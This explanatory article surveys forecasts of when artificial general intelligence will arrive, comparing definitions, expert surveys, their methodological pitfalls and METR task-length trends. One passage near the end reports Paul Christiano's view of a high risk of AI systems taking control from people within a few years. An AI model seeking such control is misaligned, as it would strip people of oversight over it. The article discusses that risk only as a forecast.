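# When experts expect artificial general intelligence, and why they disagree about paradigm shifts

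## What is being forecast, and what counts as a paradigm shift

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do. Researchers disagree widely about when it will arrive. In early 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, asked machine-learning researchers when they expected it. In Gates's *Interview with David Duvenaud* (2022), Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, answers that in five or ten years expensive systems will start to do some intellectual work, such as a lawyer's, reasonably well compared with people. In a talk that summer, Gates (2022) reported that other researchers gave dates more than 200 years away and that some said AGI would never happen.

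Readers can't judge between forecasts of artificial general intelligence from the dates alone. They also need to know what each forecaster meant by the term, whether the date is a best guess or the middle of a wide range, what the forecaster thought would have to change in the technology first, and what information the forecaster had access to.

### Definitions of the target

AGI has no agreed definition. The World Economic Forum used "smarter than humans at just about everything" when introducing a conversation between the heads of two AI companies, but this provides no specific test for whether a system qualifies. Gates used Wikipedia's definition, the ability to "understand or learn any intellectual task that a human being can". Because the ability to learn is enough under this definition, a system could in principle qualify before it had learned any job.

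Surveys need tighter definitions. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, defines two terms. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore cases where being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. In October 2023 the pooled answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. The gap is surprising because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably fill every occupation.

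Even specialists mix these definitions up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND that language models drafted and the researchers checked, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, whereas the survey's wording requires only that the machines could be built. The review also defines HLMI, following Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is a much lower bar than "every task" in the survey's definition of HLMI.

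A newer definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, industry and policy people, and practiced forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labor. Panelists forecast whether more than half of the panel will agree that AGI has arrived, so the question is settled by a vote rather than a test. A footnote in the same post describes the bar as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is stricter than outperforming the 90th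 percentile.

| | HLMI | FAOL | AGI in LEAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work covered | Every task | Every occupation | 90% of non-physical tasks in each non-physical occupation |
| Standard | Better than human workers | Better than human workers | Better than the 90th-percentile professional |
| Cost | Below human cost | Below human cost | Up to five times human cost |
| What must exist | Machines able to do it | The ability to build such machines | A product on sale |

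Suppose a company sells a system that does the desk work of every office profession, including law, accounting and programming, better than nine in ten people in that profession, at twice their cost. The system is AGI under LEAP's criteria. It is not HLMI, because it costs more than a person and cannot rewire a house. Even at a tenth of the price, it would not be HLMI until robots could do the wiring. If it instead cost eight times as much as a professional, it would fail LEAP's criteria too, though many people who watched it work would say that AGI had arrived.

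Duvenaud was thinking of something like that expensive case when he answered five or ten years. Costly systems in some domains would meet none of the definitions in the table. Gates asked most interviewees about systems with the cognitive capacities to be a chief executive. Part of the gap between "ten years" and "200 years" therefore exists because the answers forecast different events.

Forecasting platforms, where anyone can submit predictions and build up a track record, need conditions that a referee can check, which narrows what they forecast. In 2022 Metaculus defined "weakly general" AI by four achievements, which Gates lists: passing a version of the Turing test (fooling a judge in conversation), scoring 90% on tricky pronoun puzzles, reaching the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learning the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The community's forecast for this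 was 2030. A system could do all four and still be unable to do a human job. Sarma and colleagues think this narrowing probably makes platform forecasts earlier than those from expert surveys.

AGI forecasts can refer to three different things: the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it; its deployment in widely used products; and measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. The gaps between these can be long. Productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption, although software spreads faster than electrical wiring. Computer scientists usually forecast the capability and economists the effects, so "AGI by 2030" and "no major labor impact until 2045" can both be correct.

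### Timelines and medians

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Because nobody knows the year, a careful forecaster gives a range of probabilities instead of a single date, with some chance that AGI arrives by 2030, a higher chance by 2040, and perhaps some chance that it never arrives. The median is the year by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving.

AI Impacts collects these spreads in two ways. It asks half of its respondents for the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. Analysts fit a smooth rising curve through each person's three points. They then combine several people's probabilities into one, most simply by averaging, which is called pooling. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps take judgment.

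An invented example shows what a median leaves out. At the end of 2026 Ana and Ben both give 2046 as their median.

| Chance of AGI by the end of | 2031 | 2036 | 2046 | 2066 | 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 25% | 35% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Ben | 2% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 98% |
| Average | 13.5% | 22.5% | 50% | 75% | 84% |

Ana thinks that present methods may well be enough, but that if they are not, the wait could be very long. Ben expects steady progress with no surprises. Their probabilities for 2031 differ by a factor of twelve, yet a headline reading "experts say 2046" would make them appear to agree. Averaging their probabilities for 2031 gives a number neither of them believes. Forecasts vary even more in real groups. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* plots each respondent's curve separately, and almost every combination of year and probability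 is close to someone's forecast.

A median forecast can also be conditional. LEAP's experts, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100.

Some quoted years are not medians. When Gates pressed him, Duvenaud agreed to roughly ten years for expensive AGI and twenty for cheaper AGI, then said these were the mode of a log-normal distribution and added "maybe 10 or 20 years" as a correction. The mode is the most likely date. A log-normal is a lopsided distribution, and here its long tail of late dates makes the median later than the mode. The median equals the mode multiplied by e^(σ²), where σ measures how wide the uncertainty is. With a mode of 20 years and σ = 0.7, the median is about 33 years. So with Duvenaud's correction, the forecast that circulates as "AGI in twenty years" was nearer to thirty or forty, which from 2022 means the 2050s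 or early 2060s.

### Present methods and paradigm shifts

The leading systems of 2026 are large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, arranged in layers, that turns an input into an output through many simple calculations. At first the numbers are random and the output is noise. Developers then train the network on an enormous body of text. It predicts the next word or piece of a word, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts every number slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. The network learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning because predicting well across that much text requires them.

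After that, developers train the model on examples of instructions carried out well, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best on verifiable tasks, where a computer can check the result, such as writing a mathematical proof or a program that comes with tests. A computer can't check a business strategy in the same way, and much of the argument over present methods is about how far skills learned on verifiable tasks carry over to other tasks.

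Scaling means improving AI by using more computing power, data and training with broadly the same methods. Its best-known defense is computer scientist Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson". Gates summarizes it as the claim that general methods that make use of computation eventually far outperform methods built on human knowledge of a subject.

A paradigm is the family of methods a field builds on at a given time, and a paradigm shift replaces that family with one based on a different basic idea. AI has been through at least one such shift, from symbolic AI to deep learning. Under symbolic AI, which dominated the field's early decades, programmers wrote down knowledge as explicit facts and rules, so a program could recognize a cat only if someone had specified what makes a cat. The shift happened in stages. In an intermediate period of statistical methods, engineers chose by hand what the program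 should measure in a picture, and the program learned only how to weigh those measurements. In deep learning, which took over after about 2011, a many-layered network learns from labeled pictures what to look for, so its knowledge comes from data rather than from a programmer. Much of what programmers had built for symbolic AI was no use to the researchers who followed.

By that standard, a larger network, a faster chip or cleaner training text is an improvement within the paradigm. Adding reinforcement learning to text prediction is harder to classify. Some people call it a new paradigm, but it trains the same networks on the same hardware, and the companies that were ahead did not have to start over.

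Researchers use "paradigm shift" for changes of very different sizes, from a new training method that a company might find next year to a complete neuroscience. The computational neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* (2022), an anonymous transcript from Gates's interviews, thought general AI very unlikely with existing approaches and put it "50 plus years" away, but did not know whether that meant a hundred years or a thousand. The researcher thought the missing pieces included chips whose circuits behave like neurons, agents with bodies that perceive and learn at the same time, and a real understanding of what trained networks are doing. The chips would be a drastic change of hardware, but as the researcher describes them they would still run neural networks. Learning continuously from experience would change how systems train, and may or may not require a different basic idea. Others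 among Gates's interviewees thought a much larger advance was needed, and said AGI would have to wait until science fully understood the brain.

### Who makes the forecasts

Academic researchers know first-hand how the methods work and where they fail, and most of the large surveys draw on them. For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts contacted people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 of them responded, about 15% of those it reached. But building a system and predicting a field take different skills, and most of Gates's interviewees had never thought 50 years ahead because they have no professional incentive to. Academics also see the strongest unreleased models late or not at all. Their taste in research can also affect their forecasts. The neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* doubted that more computing power would be enough, but admitted that they didn't want to work on scaling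 and that this might be biasing their answer.

Staff at AI companies see unreleased models, failed experiments and spending plans. They also have money and reputation at stake, and a commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* argues for treating chief executives' statements as weak evidence for that reason. This seems fair for public statements, but less so for the internal measurements behind them. Inside knowledge does not settle the question, however. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

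Superforecasters are people selected for their record of accurate short-range forecasts about world events. They are practiced at putting numbers on uncertainty and have less stake in any particular method. They lack technical depth and, more seriously, a record on this kind of question, because no forecast of AGI has yet come due. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts argued over AI's risks for months and still disagreed substantially, which suggests that skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to questions like these.

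Forecasting researchers run surveys and fit curves to computing power, cost and test scores. They are the most likely to notice a trend that a scientist working on one part of the field would miss, but they tend to miss whatever nobody has measured. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan complains that forecasters prefer questions with clear yes-or-no answers, which limits them to very narrow ones. He proposes testing whole worldviews against sets of indicators instead.

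## What surveys of experts report

### The newest panel forecast

The most recent AGI forecasts from a large expert panel come from the eighth wave of LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The institute asked panelists how likely it is that more than half of them will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%. Panelists also estimated when this agreement would come, assuming it does. The experts' answers gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also answered 80%, and their 50% year was 2047.

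The 2050 figure assumes that the panel will agree this century, but there is a 20% chance that it won't. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 accounts for that chance.

| Experts' chance by the end of | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 | 2099 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assuming agreement before 2100 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Overall | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, so the overall median is around 2057 or 2058.

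This is approximate, because each input is a median across panelists, and the product of two medians need not be the median of the products. Suppose three panelists put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 40%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 50%, 90% and 20%. The medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%. But the panelists' individual chances of agreement by 2050 are 47.5%, 72% and 8%, with a median of 47.5%.

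A panel vote settles the question, so a panelist who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks colleagues will argue for five years about whether it qualifies should answer 2050. A panelist who expects the panel to mistake an impressive product for AGI should answer with a year before they expect AGI to exist.

In the same wave, the experts gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, on a benchmark run by the research organization METR. Superforecasters gave the same chance by 2028. The typical expert therefore expects about twenty years between AI that can usually do a day's programming and a majority of the panel agreeing that AGI exists. Someone who expects that gap to be five years can accept the panel's other forecasts and still expect AGI in the 2030s.

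LEAP's design is unusually careful. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that the institute began monthly surveys in June 2025 and plans to continue them for at least three years. It recruited from lists of highly cited AI scientists, economists who study AI, staff at leading AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. By the first release, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy, which are scored so that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. The prizes mainly encourage accuracy on short-range questions, because an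 AGI forecast for 2050 can't win one soon.

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether individuals change their minds. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Although AI advanced quickly in the nine months between surveys, average ratings rose only slightly among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

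The institute's posts on the next two waves, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, cover the surveys through July 7, 2026, and include no new forecast date for AGI.

### Surveys of AI researchers since 2012

Before LEAP, most surveys went to academic authors, and none questioned the same people every month. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a survey to participants in two conferences, members of a Greek AI association and the hundred most-cited AI researchers. AI Impacts surveyed authors at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML in 2016 and 2022, and expanded to six venues in 2023. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, presents the AI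 Impacts results side by side. It was published in October 2025, but its most recent responses date from October 2023.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | What machines must be able to do | 50% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
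| 2019 | 524 | 20% | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | HLMI | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | HLMI | 2047 |

The apparent increase in experts' caution after 2013, which later surveys seem to reverse, is probably an artifact. Müller and Bostrom asked about a much less demanding milestone, and 72 of their 170 respondents came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, whose participants gave a median of 2040. The 29 respondents from the most-cited list gave a median of 2050.

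The drop from 2060 to 2047 is better evidence of a real change. AI Impacts used the same definition in both surveys, and the wider invitation list in 2023 doesn't explain the shift. The 2022 survey sampled only researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at those conferences gave answers close to those of the full group. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. In the six years before that, the HLMI date had moved by only one year.

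Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less than the forecast for AI that can do everything, which moved thirteen years earlier. AI Impacts asked about 32 tasks in both years, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, and on average the expected date moved one year earlier. Eleven of the 32 moved later. Researchers may have learned something about generality from ChatGPT that the task list doesn't capture. Or their forecast for "everything" may never have depended much on their forecasts for individual tasks.

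### How thousands of answers become one date

Before fitting curves to the 2023 answers on HLMI, Grace and colleagues dropped answers from about 200 people who gave lower probabilities for later years. That is impossible, since a milestone reached by 2040 has also been reached by 2050. This and other exclusions left 1,714 usable answers.

They then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. A gamma distribution is a lopsided curve that starts at zero and has a long tail of late dates. Two numbers fix its shape and its width, so it can pass close to three points but usually not through all of them. The fitted curve for person *i*, written Fᵢ(t), gives that person's chance that HLMI exists within *t* years. The pooled forecast is the plain average of these curves across all N people:

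F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

The pooled median is the year in which this average crosses 50%.

Averaging probabilities limits how far one extreme answer can move the result. When a respondent wrote "never", the researchers entered 100 million years. That person then contributes roughly zero probability for every year of interest, which lowers the pooled curve by only one person's share. If the researchers averaged the years instead, a single entry of 100 million would outweigh all the other answers. Müller and Bostrom's data show a milder version of this effect, with a median of 2040 for a 50% chance and a mean of 2081.

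The pooled forecast from the 2023 survey gives a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027, but that may not be any individual researcher's view. The pooled figure would also be 10% if one researcher in eight gave 80% and the rest gave 0%. Individual answers varied so much that a confident minority probably accounts for much of the early part of the pooled curve.

### What the wording changes

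AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to different versions of its questions, so a large difference between the groups' answers must come from the questions.

In one experiment, half of the respondents named years for fixed probabilities, and half gave probabilities for fixed years. Someone with a settled view should give matching answers either way. But Grace and colleagues found a median wait of 17 years from 2023 (2040) in the group that named years and 34 years (2057) in the group that gave probabilities. The headline date of 2047 comes from pooling the two groups.

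In the 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts surveys, respondents also gave earlier dates when asked to name years than when asked for probabilities. Nobody has shown which form comes closer to what people believe. The difference affects comparisons with LEAP, whose panelists also named years. If they react to wording as the conference authors did, asking them for probabilities would have made the panel's AGI date even later.

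The other large effect is the gap between the forecast dates for HLMI (2047) and full automation of labor (2116). The gap exceeded sixty years in all three AI Impacts surveys. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why, but they point to two differences in the questions. Before forecasting HLMI, respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before forecasting full automation, they estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated.

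That last step seems a likely cause of the gap. People who have just thought of the hardest job to automate and put a date on it have a specific obstacle in mind when they answer the general question. "Every task" is just as demanding if taken literally, but it is easy to read as "tasks in general". If so, the later date comes from people who took "all" literally, and the earlier one may be closer to a forecast of AI that does most things. A reader interested in most of the economy could then reasonably prefer the HLMI date, and a reader interested in the last job to be automated could prefer the later one. This is a guess, and nobody has tested it by removing the step.

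Grace and colleagues also derived a rough third estimate by asking each respondent how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. An area that had covered a quarter of the distance in five years would need fifteen more at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, near the HLMI answer and far below the 93 years for full automation. The projection is based on constant progress, although 60% of respondents said their area had sped up in the second half of their time in it.

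A change of wording moved the answers by 17 years in one case and by about 70 in the other, while a dramatic year for public AI moved them by 13. Most researchers seem to come up with a date for human-level AI when asked, based on whatever the question brings to mind. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive. Comparisons over time within a single wording are more reliable than the dates themselves, because the wording presumably affects the answers in the same way each time. The surveys are therefore good evidence that researchers moved their forecasts much earlier in 2023, but not that they expect human-level AI in 2047.

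### A share of votes reported as a probability

The LEAP team designed its questions to avoid vagueness, but one question in the first wave, in summer 2025, still went wrong. It described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. In the slow one, it remains a useful assistant. The first release of the results, by Murphy and colleagues, reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

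The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the discrepancy, and a pseudonymous critic, titotal, worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

A forecast of how a panel will judge progress mixes the forecaster's beliefs about progress with her beliefs about the panel. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She also thinks the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice is 90% if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. Her overall probability that "rapid" will be the most common choice is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

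When a question asks for a share of the panel, the best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP penalizes the square of the error, which rewards reporting the average of the possible shares. In an example by titotal, a panelist with the same 23% belief should answer about 35% under that rule, but about 20% under a rule that penalizes the size of the error rather than its square. Probably few experts did this arithmetic after reading more than three pages of scenario descriptions. At least one respondent, himself a superforecaster, said afterwards that he had misread the question.

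The institute corrected the text to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the rapid scenario fits best. Its researchers defended the design, arguing that nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" unless someone rules on whether it happened, and that a panel vote provides a ruling. They also pointed out that the paper's main findings rest on many other questions. Both points are fair, but the correction fixes only the description of the result. Some respondents probably gave their own probability of rapid progress while others estimated a share of votes, and their answers can't now be separated. Copies of the paper with the old wording still circulate, but the 23% figure is best left out of arguments about timelines.

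A commenter on the critique raised another objection, which the correction doesn't address. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, and respondents had no slower option. Experts who expected less progress had to pick the same answer as those who expected exactly that much, and they may have taken the description as a hint about what counts as pessimistic.

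The AGI question in the eighth wave is easier to interpret because respondents estimated the probability of a majority vote. The 80% is therefore a probability, though of the vote's outcome rather than of AGI itself.

### Uncertainty within people and disagreement between them

A wide spread of forecasts can arise because each expert is unsure, or because the experts are individually fairly sure and disagree. On many questions LEAP asks for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, which lets the researchers tell these apart. They fit a distribution to each person's answers, pool the distributions and split the variance, a standard measure of spread, with an identity from probability theory:

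total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of people's average forecasts

Suppose one forecaster's estimate centers on 2040 and another's on 2060, each with a standard deviation of ten years. Each forecaster's own variance is 10², or 100. Their centers are each ten years from the average of 2050, so the variance between them is also 100. Half of the total variance of 200 therefore comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty, and half from the disagreement between them.

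Murphy and colleagues found that each expert's own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation, and disagreement between experts for 51%, across all the questions in the first three waves that allowed the calculation. For example, experts forecast the share of American work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030. The middle half of their best guesses ran from 9% to 30%, and the typical expert's own middle range ran from 9% to 28%.

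These questions concerned topics such as electricity use, drug sales and test scores, so the even split may not hold for AGI dates. If it roughly does, identifying the expert with the best central estimate would remove only about half of the spread, because that expert is uncertain too. People also sound more certain in public arguments about timelines than similar people do when asked for a range.

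Profession didn't explain much of the disagreement either, since differences between the panel's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small and rarely statistically significant. Most of the surveys collect dates but not the reasoning behind them, so they are less informative about what does divide experts. An exception is a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

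### Who is invited and who answers

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees for their AGI timelines before the meeting. The attendees were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and the study of risks to humanity's survival, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers published. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the latest was 2045, which is still earlier than the date the median LEAP expert gave three months later.

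An easier target can't explain this, because the organizers defined AGI more strictly than LEAP does. Their definition requires AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. That includes much physical work, which LEAP's definition leaves out, and it requires AI to cost less than people, whereas LEAP allows it to cost up to five times as much. One respondent said their dates would be one to three years earlier if the definition covered only computer jobs.

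The selection of respondents explains at least part of the difference. People who think AGI is a century away have little reason to spend their careers preventing an AI catastrophe in the 2030s, so few of them become leaders in the field and get invited. Those who attend read one another's work and share many assumptions, so their 59 answers provide less evidence than 59 independent ones would. They may also expect AGI early because they have studied the question more closely than the average conference author. The survey can't distinguish between these two explanations, and under either one, the narrow range of dates isn't evidence of accuracy.

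Surveys that anyone can enter also attract enthusiasts. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the people who chose to enter a forecasting survey about AI in 2025 gave a median forecast of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task.

AI Impacts tried hard to avoid this. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and it offered $50 for a survey that took about sixteen minutes. Grace and colleagues then compared samples of people who had answered and people who hadn't. Researchers working in industry were only 61% as common among those who answered as among those who hadn't. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia 84% as likely. The shortage of respondents from Asia probably makes the pooled date slightly too late, since those who had studied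 there as undergraduates expected HLMI about eleven years sooner than the rest. The shortage of senior people probably matters little, because citation counts had no significant effect on the HLMI dates. A larger problem, seen in the wording experiments, is that the broad invitation brings in thousands of people who have barely considered the question.

LEAP sits between these extremes. By the first release, 280 of the 4,013 people on the institute's expanded recruitment lists, or about 7%, had completed a survey. (Others joined through referrals.) That is a lower rate than AI Impacts achieved, though a year of monthly surveys is a much larger request. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members work on AI risk, made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents, which probably makes the forecasts earlier. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18% of invitees but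 8% of respondents, which probably makes the forecasts later if staff share any of their employers' public optimism.

The researchers corrected for both by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups and less to answers from overrepresented ones. The main results hardly changed, which is somewhat reassuring, but weighting works only if the company employees who joined think like those who declined. It can't supply the missing answer if, for example, an engineer declines to fill in a monthly survey about the 2040s because they believe AGI is two years away.

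Forecasting records would be a good way to choose between these groups, but so far they haven't helped much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well on a set of questions about AI progress during 2025.

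## The view that present methods will reach general AI within years

Some people who study AI progress full-time expect AGI decades before 2050, the median LEAP expert's date. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, estimated a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Forecasts this early usually rest on two arguments. The first is that the measured growth in the length of tasks AI can complete will continue. The second is that AI already speeds up AI research, so progress will get faster.

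People who think that large language models lack something essential can still accept the research argument. They can expect AGI soon if they think the models will become good enough at research to find what is missing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that companies would automate AI research first and only then achieve "all of those wonderful paradigm shifts".

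### What its holders forecast

The 35–65% figure comes from the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10. The update forecasts when two kinds of AI will arrive. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists, roughly, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to what most people mean by AGI. All of the authors think an SAR will probably arrive during 2027, and the 35–65% is for TED-AI. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose.

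Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, forecasts an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over people, rather than the arrival of general AI. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, according to Forbes Australia, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in a podcast the same month Christiano thought a takeover possible within 6 to 12 months. A takeover could happen before AI can do every job, or not happen even after it can, and a "high risk" within three years is not a median forecast. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

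Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He wrote in October 2024 that it could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), by September 2026 he was arguing that AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI, and calling on the industry to slow down. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2023 that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

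The news site Defense One brought the early dates to more readers on November 19, 2026, when Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. "As soon as" gives only the early end of a range, so Ana and Ben from the earlier example could both agree with the statement.

### The trend in task length

METR defines the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It pays people to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed, using a geometric mean so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's results:

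p(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/h)^b)

Here p(T) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time T, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, which is its 50% time horizon. Its 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/b). If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours. If b is 0.7, its 80% horizon is about 1 hour 40 minutes.

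A model that fails a few very easy tasks gets a shallower curve, which lowers its 80% horizon and raises its 50% horizon. In March 2026, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternative curves cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The choice of tasks adds uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. That is a 1,500-fold increase in six years, or a doubling about every seven months. Growth has sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR revised its task suite in January 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* gave a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models, or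 a tenfold increase per year.

If the doubling time d stays constant, the horizon after time t is

h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/d)

where h₀ is the starting horizon. The wait for any longer horizon h is then d · log₂(h/h₀). Take an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, the figure for May 2026, and ask when it reaches 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The ratio is 54, which is about 5.75 doublings.

| Doubling time | 3.5 months | 135 days | 210 days |
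| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait from May 2026 | 1.7 years | 2.1 years | 3.3 years |
| Month-long tasks at 80% success | Early 2028 | Mid-2028 | Late 2029 |

The starting figure affects the dates less than the doubling time does. If an alternative curve doubled the starting figure to 6.2 hours, each date would come one doubling time sooner, which is seven months at most. An error in the doubling time affects all 5.75 doublings.

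The doubling time may also not be constant. Suppose that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 135 days. AI would then reach month-long tasks after 1.7 years instead of 2.1. The gap widens for longer tasks, and because each doubling is shorter than the last, even an infinite number of them would take only 1,350 days, or 3.7 years. An infinite horizon would mean that AI no longer does worse on longer tasks than people do. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call disagreement over this acceleration a huge weakness of forecasting from time horizons, because small differences in it lead to vastly different dates.

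METR can't yet check a forecast of month-long tasks, because no task in its revised suite takes more than 30 hours. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). If the time horizon of the best models kept doubling every 135 days, it would have grown from 3.1 hours in May 2026 to about nine by early December, so these models are already approaching lengths at which the suite has few tasks.

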